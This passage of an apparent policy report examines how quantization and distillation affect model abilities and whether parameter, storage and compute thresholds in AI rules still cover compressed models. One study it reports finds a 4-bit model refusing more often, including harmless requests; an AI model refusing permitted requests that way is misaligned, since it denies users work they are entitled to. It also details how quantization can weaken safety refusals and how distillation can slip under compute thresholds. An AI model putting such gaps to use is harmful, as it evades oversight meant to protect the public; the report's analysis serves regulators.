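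Google's Gemma-4-31B resolved 66.7% of the telephone requests at 16 bits and 65.4% at four bits, a difference well within the noise. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The four-bit version made almost entirely the same mistakes as the 16-bit version, but more often. The final score barely changed because the test ends an attempt only after ten failed calls. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

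Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and setting. In Qwen3.6-27B, the model behind Bonsai, the share of calls to unavailable tools stayed below half a percent. Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization mostly amplifies a weakness the model already has. They also found that prompting the model to diagnose the error and try again after each failed call removed the damage in Gemma. This simple remedy would help less where the first mistake can't be undone, for instance if an agent sends a payment to the wrong account.

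With fewer bits, tool use can fail almost completely. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on tool tasks in Polish, at precisions from eight bits down to two. Performance collapsed in all three between three bits and two. The largest model's task completion rate fell from 71.6% to 4.5%. It mostly failed by inventing an answer at the first step, while the smallest took many steps without making progress.

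Results like these need careful checking. In Prejzner's first run, the collapse seemed to come between four bits and three because the scoring rejected correct calculations that the model had rounded. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recover when a tool temporarily fails. The 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B did anywhere from 50 points worse to 35 points better than the 4-bit version, depending on the wording of the prompt, so a single test of a compressed agent is weak evidence.

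### Factual knowledge in very small models

The largest losses in recent work are of stored facts. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) extended Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on invented biographies to low-precision training. Each invented person has a name and six attributes, such as a birth date and a university. Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured how much a model had learned by comparing its prediction error with the error from guessing, converting the difference to bits, and dividing by the number of parameters.

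The researchers trained models with about 2.5 million to 50 million parameters from scratch, showing them each person's facts 1,000 times. They deliberately included 2.25 bits of facts per parameter, more than a model could hold. At 16 bits, the 25-million-parameter model stored 1.72 bits per parameter. The compressed versions stored the following amounts.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Ternary |
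|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding after training (best result) | 1.71 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-precision training, standard schedule | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Low-precision training, improved schedule | 1.68 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Rounding a finished model to four bits removed about 90% of its measured knowledge, and rounding to fewer bits removed all of it. With quantization-aware training on the standard schedule, the 4-bit model kept 58% of what the 16-bit model stored, and the ternary model kept 9%. The improved schedule raised those shares to 71% and 24%.

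The schedule matters because the ternary models learned many of the facts and then lost most of them late in training. This happened when the adjustments to the weights stayed fairly small for a long time. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the problem to the birth month, which none of the ternary models learned to predict. The output weights for the twelve months kept growing without improving the predictions. When the researchers removed the month from the biographies, or made it predictable from the person's first name, the models no longer lost the facts. The improved schedule keeps the adjustments large for the first 90% of training and then shrinks them quickly.

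With the standard schedule, the 25-million-parameter ternary model had 1.58 times the perplexity of the 16-bit model but stored about an eleventh as many facts, so a developer who looked only at perplexity could easily have missed the loss.

There are several reasons why a large model might not forget as much:

- Bonsai has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the model in the table, and its training text probably didn't fill it with facts to the limit. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar used only 371,000 people, instead of the usual 1.1 to 2 million, the ternary models kept 49% of the 16-bit model's knowledge at 25 million parameters and 78% at 50 million.
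- The late collapse required a detail that the model could never learn to predict. Paudel and Sheshappanavar don't know whether ordinary text causes the same problem.
- They didn't test methods that learn a codebook, which work much better than ordinary rounding at two bits.
- Their measure adds up the errors on all six attributes, so a very confident wrong guess about one can cancel out real knowledge of another. They leave open how much of the late collapse is truly lost knowledge.

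Within the experiment, however, larger models did not do better. When the number of facts grew in proportion to model size, the share that ternary models kept fell from 36% at 2.5 million parameters to 6% at 50 million. With the improved schedule, the share stayed at about a quarter from 10 million parameters upward. The experiment is a good reason to test large compressed models on obscure facts, but we can't use it to predict how many those models have forgotten.

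### Trying several times

Coding ability is easier to recover than facts, because a computer can run several attempts and check which one works. Suppose that a model solves a certain problem half the time, and its compressed copy solves it only 30% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on each attempt. With two attempts, the compressed copy succeeds 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time, slightly more often than the original with one. But if the copy has lost something essential and p is zero, more attempts won't help.

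*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) tested the one-bit Bonsai and the 16-bit Qwen3.6-27B on programming tasks. For each task, the model wrote several programs, and the system chose one that passed a set of visible tests. A separate set of hidden tests determined whether that program was correct.

| Test | 16-bit, one try | One-bit, one try | One-bit, several tries | Tries used |
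|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 2 |
| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 68.9% | 79.8% | 4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 14.6% | 20.9% | 2 |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 19.2% | 29.9% | 2 |

The one-bit model thus needed two to four tries to match the original's score on a single try. This comparison favors the one-bit model, since the original could also try again. When both models had 50 tries, their scores were within about a point of each other on three of the tests, and the original led by 3.6 points on BigCodeBench. Compression had made the model less reliable, but with enough tries it could still solve nearly as many problems.

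Extra tries can add less time than their number suggests, because a computer running a model for one user spends much of its time reading the weights from memory and can use each reading for several tries at once. Even so, on three of the four tests, the one-bit model took longer to match the original than the original took to give a single answer, up to 2.4 times as long. The result also depends on the machine. With four tries, the one-bit model was slower than the original on a computer with Apple's M3 Max chip, but about 1.6 times faster on one with the newer M5 Pro.

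Retrying also helps models with fewer parameters. With eight tries, a 7-billion-parameter coding model matched a 32-billion-parameter model's single try on one test and beat it on the other three. It used less than a quarter of the memory and was faster. A threshold of 10 billion parameters would cover only the larger model, although the smaller one could do the same programming work with more attempts.

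Galanti and colleagues also show where retrying fails. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model with four-bit weights wrote no correct program for 57% of the problems in 500 tries. On BigCodeBench, it often wrote a correct program but couldn't identify it. It scored 67.9% after 50 tries when the benchmark supplied the tests, but only 53.5% when it had to write its own, because many wrong programs passed the same tests as the correct ones.

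The experiments cover only programs written in one go. Retrying should also help with other work that a computer can check. This probably includes some hacking, since an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked. Retrying would help much less with recovering a lost fact, because the model can't easily recognize the right answer among its guesses. Someone with room for only a small file can therefore recover some of the ability lost to compression by running the model for longer, and a test that allows one attempt per problem won't measure that recovery.

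### Refusals and pre-release tests

Developers train chat models to refuse some harmful requests, and quantization can change this behavior even when it has little effect on a model's other abilities. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of storage format and model, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality stayed about the same or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Other formats caused little change, and one popular 4-bit format never shifted the refusal rate by more than three points.

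Quantization can also make a model refuse more often. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At four bits, one became more likely to continue a harmful answer once it had started, and another refused more often, including some harmless requests. The third showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit versions. Kaya then altered the weights at random by the same amount as the rounding had. On average, this had almost no effect, so the particular pattern of rounding errors matters more than their size. Developers therefore can't tell from the number of bits whether a compressed model will still refuse harmful requests, and need to test each version.

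Such tests seem to be uncommon. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) says that developers evaluate models at full precision and that people rarely recheck the compressed versions they use. One obstacle is timing, since Google announced official low-precision versions of Gemma 4 two months after the main release (*Gemma 4 QAT models*), and outsiders often publish their own. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, no mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates modified copies before people use them. Models released in four-bit form, such as gpt-oss, are an exception, because anyone who tests the released files is testing a quantized model.

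*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers publish a safety card with each model, stating that the card's results apply only to that release. Anyone who redistributes a modified model would have to update or replace the card. The proposal explicitly requires new safety tests after distillation or merging, but that requirement doesn't mention quantization.

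For open models, the accidental loss of refusals probably matters most to ordinary users, since an attacker can remove the safety training on purpose. This loss still casts doubt on Heim and Koessler's suggestion that minor variants of a tested model may not need new tests, because rounding can weaken refusals without lowering the model's other scores.

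## Whether quantizing a model takes it outside a rule

Quantization can take a model below a threshold on bytes, but not below one on parameters or training compute. To see how much difference this makes, we can apply each kind of threshold to the same four models:

- Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits
- the one-bit Bonsai version of the same model
- Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller Alibaba model, at 16 bits
- an invented 3-billion-parameter model that a company distilled from a much larger one

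PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit* lists Qwen3-8B at 8.19 billion parameters and 16.38 GB. The compute figures below assume that Alibaba trained both of its models on 36 trillion tokens. The invented model's parent has 200 billion parameters and took 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the EU would presume it has systemic risk. The company trained the small model from scratch on 4 trillion tokens of the parent's output.

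### Five thresholds and four models

Recital 98 and H.R. 8094 use the figure of one billion parameters, and the European Commission's criterion for general-purpose models is 10^23 FLOP. The other three thresholds are hypothetical. Ten gigabytes is 80 billion bits, enough for 5 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so those three would be equivalent if no model were quantized.

| Threshold | 27B, 16 bits | 27B, one bit | 8B, 16 bits | Distilled 3B, 16 bits |
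|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Covered (27 billion) | Covered (27 billion) | Covered (8.2 billion) | Covered (3 billion) |
| 10 GB of storage | Covered (54 GB) | **Not covered** (3.9 GB) | Covered (16.4 GB) | **Not covered** (6 GB) |
| 10^23 FLOP of training | Covered (5.8 × 10^24) | Covered (at least 5.8 × 10^24) | Covered (1.8 × 10^24) | **Not covered** (7.2 × 10^22) |
| 80 billion total weight bits | Covered (432 billion) | **Not covered** (30 billion) | Covered (131 billion) | **Not covered** (48 billion) |
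| 5 billion effective parameters | Covered (27 billion) | Covered (about 9.8 billion) | Covered (8.2 billion) | **Not covered** (3 billion) |

(The effective counts use the formula of Kumar and colleagues with the same illustrative constant as before, 2.5. The formula adjusts only for precision, so it gives the distilled model no credit for having a good teacher.)

Quantizing the 27-billion-parameter model takes it outside the rule only if the rule measures storage or total weight bits. Its effective parameter count falls by nearly two-thirds but stays above the threshold of 5 billion. A threshold of 10 billion effective parameters would narrowly exclude the one-bit copy, which might be right because the copy has lost some of the original's ability.

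Some developers could get under the 10 GB threshold much more easily than others. Alibaba could store Qwen3-8B at eight bits per weight, which takes a little over 8 GB and loses almost no ability. To get a 27-billion-parameter model below 10 GB, a developer has to use fewer than 2.96 bits per weight. The conventional "2-bit" build, at 9.4 GB, is small enough but keeps only 85.5% of the original's average score. To get under 10 GB with most of the ability intact, a developer would need something like PrismML's method.

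### Whether the storage rule misses the stronger model

The 10 GB threshold covers an uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model but misses a compressed one with 27 billion. This is backward if the larger model is more capable, which depends on the 8-billion-parameter model chosen for comparison. PrismML has published scores on the same six tests for its one-bit 27B model and several uncompressed models of about 8 billion parameters. The first column below comes from PrismML's model card, which the user thoddnn reposted in *Bonsai-27B-mlx-1bit*.

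| Test | One-bit Bonsai 27B (3.9 GB) | Qwen3-8B (16 GB) | Llama 3.1 8B (16 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 82.8 | 83.0 | 72.9 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 64.0 | 55.0 | 51.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.8 | 93.0 | 87.9 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 89.6 | 82.3 | 75.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.1 | 84.2 | 51.5 |
| BFCL (tool calling) | 70.7 | 81.0 | not reported |

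The one-bit model beats Llama 3.1 8B on all five tests they share, so in this case the storage rule covers the weaker model but not the stronger one. The one-bit model and Qwen3-8B perform about equally overall, both averaging just under 80, though the one-bit model is better at reasoning and coding and worse at following instructions and calling tools. The comparison is rough because PrismML ran the two sets of tests about four months apart, and because it let the 27B model reason at length before answering but doesn't specify whether the smaller models could.

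The ternary version of Bonsai is a better example. It scored 88.05 on MMLU-Redux, five points above Qwen3-8B, and its 7.2 GB file is well below the threshold. Even equal scores would be a problem for a storage rule, since it would cover only one of two equally capable models, the one whose developer left the file uncompressed.

Packaging can also affect whether a storage threshold covers a model. The one-bit Bonsai takes up 3.9 GB in its most compact form and 5.13 GB in the format for Apple computers, which includes the image-processing component and stores two values per group of weights when one would be enough. OsaurusAI's *Bonsai-27b-1bit-JANG*, a third-party conversion, takes up 4.67 GB on disk, but the software that runs it expands each one-bit code to two bits in memory, which brings the language weights to about 7.7 GB. A 5 GB threshold would therefore cover some of these packages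 and not others, although they all contain the same language model.

PrismML also offers an optional helper network that speeds up the main model by drafting text ahead of it. The helper takes up 1.79 GB compressed and 7.29 GB at 16 bits. If PrismML bundled the 16-bit helper with the 3.9 GB model, the download would be 11.2 GB and the 10 GB rule would cover it. PrismML could avoid this by offering the helper as a separate download, which would not change the quality of the main model's answers.

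### Packed files that seem to have fewer parameters

A parameter threshold does not have this problem in principle, but someone still has to count the parameters correctly. Many open models come in a format called safetensors, in which each file starts with a header listing the type and dimensions of every block of numbers. According to Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, the site uses this header to display information about a model, and anyone can read it without downloading the weights. Multiplying the dimensions of each block and adding the results gives the number of stored values.

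In an uncompressed file, that number is close to the parameter count. It can be slightly too high because some files also store fixed tables that training never changes. The file header for OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, lists 137 million values, although the model has 124 million parameters.

A parameter count taken from a quantized file can be far too low. Computers handle 32-bit numbers more easily than 4-bit ones, so many tools pack eight 4-bit weights into one 32-bit number. Software that counts stored numbers then counts those eight weights as one. At one bit per weight, a single stored number can hold 32 weights.

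This has affected the parameter counts on Hugging Face. In 2024, the site listed tclf90's *qwen2.5-72b-instruct-gptq-int4*, a four-bit copy of a 72-billion-parameter model, at 11.9 billion parameters. It has also listed mlx-community's *Qwen3-8B-8bit* at 2 billion, and a mirror of the page for PrismML's *Bonsai-4B-mlx-1bit* shows 0.2 billion. Hugging Face's Bonsai 27B collection page lists the same one-bit model at 27 billion in one format and 2 billion in another.

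| Model | Actual parameters | Weights per stored number | Count shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit | 72 billion | 8 | 11.9 billion |
| Qwen3-8B, 8-bit | 8.2 billion | 4 | 2 billion |
| Ternary Bonsai 27B, Apple format | 27 billion | 16 | 3 billion |
| 1-bit Bonsai 27B, Apple format | 27 billion | 32 | 2 billion |
| 1-bit Bonsai 4B, Apple format | 4.0 billion | 32 | 0.2 billion |

The last figure, 0.2 billion, can be reproduced by counting stored numbers instead of weights. Four billion one-bit weights fit into 125 million 32-bit numbers. Each group of 128 weights also has two 16-bit values, which adds 62.5 million, for a total of 187.5 million. This is the only model in the table whose parameter count falls below one billion because of the error.

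Other software miscounts parameters by a different factor. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Less Trainable Parameters after quantization*, a programmer found that a quantized model's weight matrices had half as many elements as before, which happens when a tool packs two 4-bit weights into each byte. The apparent parameter count of a 4-bit model can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or eight, depending on which tool packed it.

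Jeronymous complained in *Wrong automatic detection of nb of parameters & precision (dataset card bug)* that Hugging Face showed the wrong parameter count for a 4-bit model with 6.7 billion parameters. Pruna AI, which had uploaded the model, raised the matter with Hugging Face and suspected that the site had misread the type of number in the file.

Hugging Face's current parser, the program that reads these headers, can account for quantization. It has fields for the quantization method and bit-width listed in a model's settings file, and for a total parameter count written into the weight file. But the uploader supplies all of this information and could omit it or get it wrong.

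It would also be hard for a regulator to write one program that works for every quantized file. *How much of this pack is actually 4-bit?*, a web tool that inspects these files, examined nine programs that make them and found no shared naming convention. The tool's first version relied on block names and would have classed many quantized models as entirely full precision. It now relies on the type of number instead, but its developers warn that the conventions have changed before and could change again.

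A wrong parameter count on a website doesn't change anyone's legal duties. PrismML's 4-billion-parameter model has that many parameters whatever the site displays, and the European Commission asks providers for the count directly. The error matters more if officials use the site's figures to look for models whose developers haven't come forward. They could avoid it by calculating the count from the model's design (the number of layers and the dimensions of each matrix), which packing doesn't change.

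### Counts that leave some parameters out

Developers can also present a correct count in several ways. Google calls two of its small Gemma 3n models E2B and E4B, where the E stands for "effective". The models have about 5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The numbers in the names are lower mainly because they leave out lookup tables that a phone can keep outside its fast memory. Google's "effective" parameters therefore describe how much fast memory a model needs, while the effective parameter count in the table of thresholds describes how well it performs. If a law used the term "effective parameters" without defining it, developers would be tempted to choose the lower number.

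A more common practice is to leave out the embeddings. PrismML gives Qwen3-8B as 8.19 billion parameters, or 6.95 billion without them. The model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and represents each one with 4,096 numbers, once for input and once for output:

2 × 151,936 × 4,096 ≈ 1.24 billion

which accounts for the difference. For a model of this size, it makes no difference to a one-billion threshold. It would for Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has about 302 million parameters in its embeddings and 698 million elsewhere. The Commission's form asks for total parameters, which should settle the matter for embeddings and for Google's "effective" labels. H.R. 8094 just refers to "parameters".

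### Files without a recorded origin

An official who finds a model file can determine its parameter count and size, but the file contains no record of how much compute went into training it. To apply a compute threshold, the official has to know which model the file came from.

Some uploaders make it easy to identify the original model, while others provide almost no information. OsaurusAI names the PrismML model it converted and includes a report on the conversion. azyben8's *chat* is a four-bit model with an empty description and an unknown license. Hugging Face lists it as a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, but the real number could be several times higher if the site counted each packed value as one parameter.

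Even a correct count of 13 billion parameters doesn't settle whether the model meets the 10^23 FLOP criterion. Meta trained its first 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 1 trillion tokens and the Llama 2 version on 2 trillion. By the six-operations rule, the first took 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP and the second 1.6 × 10^23, so only the second meets the criterion. An investigator could compare the model's weights with both originals, but would first have to identify them as candidates and find copies.

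A participant in another forum thread, *Using the HF API for listing models are the following possible?*, points out that many originals were never on Hugging Face or have since disappeared, including the official version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The site lists a hash for each file, but the participant says it is still difficult to tell whether an upload is an original. The upload date and the number of downloads allow only a guess.

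The stated origin can also be incomplete. The page for thoddnn's copy of the one-bit Bonsai lists Qwen3.6-27B as the base model, with no link to PrismML's own upload in between. For the EU's rules on downstream modifiers this is a significant omission, because PrismML did the compressing and thoddnn only reposted the result. (In this case the copied description still names PrismML.)

A parameter threshold therefore has a practical advantage for anonymous files, even though compute is a better guide to a model's abilities.

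### Distillation

Distillation is a more direct way around a compute threshold than quantization. Someone who quantizes a model has to count the compute used to train it, but paragraph 122 of the European Commission's guidelines lets someone who distills a model leave out the compute used to train the parent model.

The small model from the table of thresholds shows how much this can matter.

| What the developer counts | Total (FLOP) |
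|---|---|
| Training the small model on 4 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| The same, plus generating those tokens with the parent | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| The same, if the parent generated ten times as much text and the developer kept a tenth | 1.6 × 10^25 |

For the 10^23 criterion, the Commission counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, so the first row applies and the model falls below the threshold. For the 10^25 presumption of systemic risk, the developer must also count the compute used to generate any text that isn't publicly accessible, including text it discarded. A 3-billion-parameter model could therefore exceed the systemic-risk threshold if its developer discarded enough of the text it generated. The developer can leave out the compute used to generate public text, so on a literal reading it could cut its total more than 200-fold, back to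 7.2 × 10^22, by publishing the text.

A model below 10^23 FLOP isn't necessarily exempt, because if it is well distilled, it might be versatile enough to count as general-purpose. DLA Piper, an international law firm, notes that the draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, which would have covered this model without an exception.

DLA Piper's summary of the final guidelines says that the compute used to create the original model must be taken into account for both distilled and quantized versions. This is correct for quantization but contradicts paragraph 122 on distillation. The summary could still be right for some distilled models, because developers sometimes prune a large model and then distill the original into what is left. Such a model starts from existing weights, and the Commission counts the compute used to produce them. A company that relied on the summary for an ordinary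 distilled model would overestimate its training compute and might take on duties it doesn't have.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identified this gap before the Commission published its guidelines. They worried that a developer could use an existing model to train an equally capable new one while staying below a threshold the new model would otherwise have crossed. They recommended that the US and the EU account for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model in this way.

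With that adjustment, the small model would count as 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, above the line for general-purpose models but far below 10^25. It would come under the basic duties without being treated like its parent. The tenfold factor is rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took their estimates of compute savings from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

As Pistillo and Villalobos describe, California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy of a covered model with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". That wording would include a copy quantized to four bits or one bit. A distilled model isn't a copy of its parent, so it would probably have fallen outside the definition unless it qualified on its own.

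### Possible escapes and actual cases

No law sets a storage threshold, so no developer can have quantized a model to escape one. If a legislature adopted one, many developers' models would fall below it without any attempt at evasion, because developers already compress models for other reasons.

Distillation could let developers avoid an existing threshold, but Pistillo and Villalobos describe this as a potential loophole and don't report catching a company exploiting it. DeepSeek transferred a good deal of ability when it distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-32B, and the Commission's method would not count R1's own training compute toward the distilled model's total. But DeepSeek released the distilled model in January 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied, and developers have enough reason to distill models just to make cheaper ones.

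To show that a company distilled a model to avoid a rule, a regulator would need evidence of intent, such as internal plans that mention the threshold. The Commission expects providers to document the assumptions behind their compute estimates. A regulator could learn from those records that a company had left out the compute used to train the parent model, but the guidelines allow companies to leave it out.
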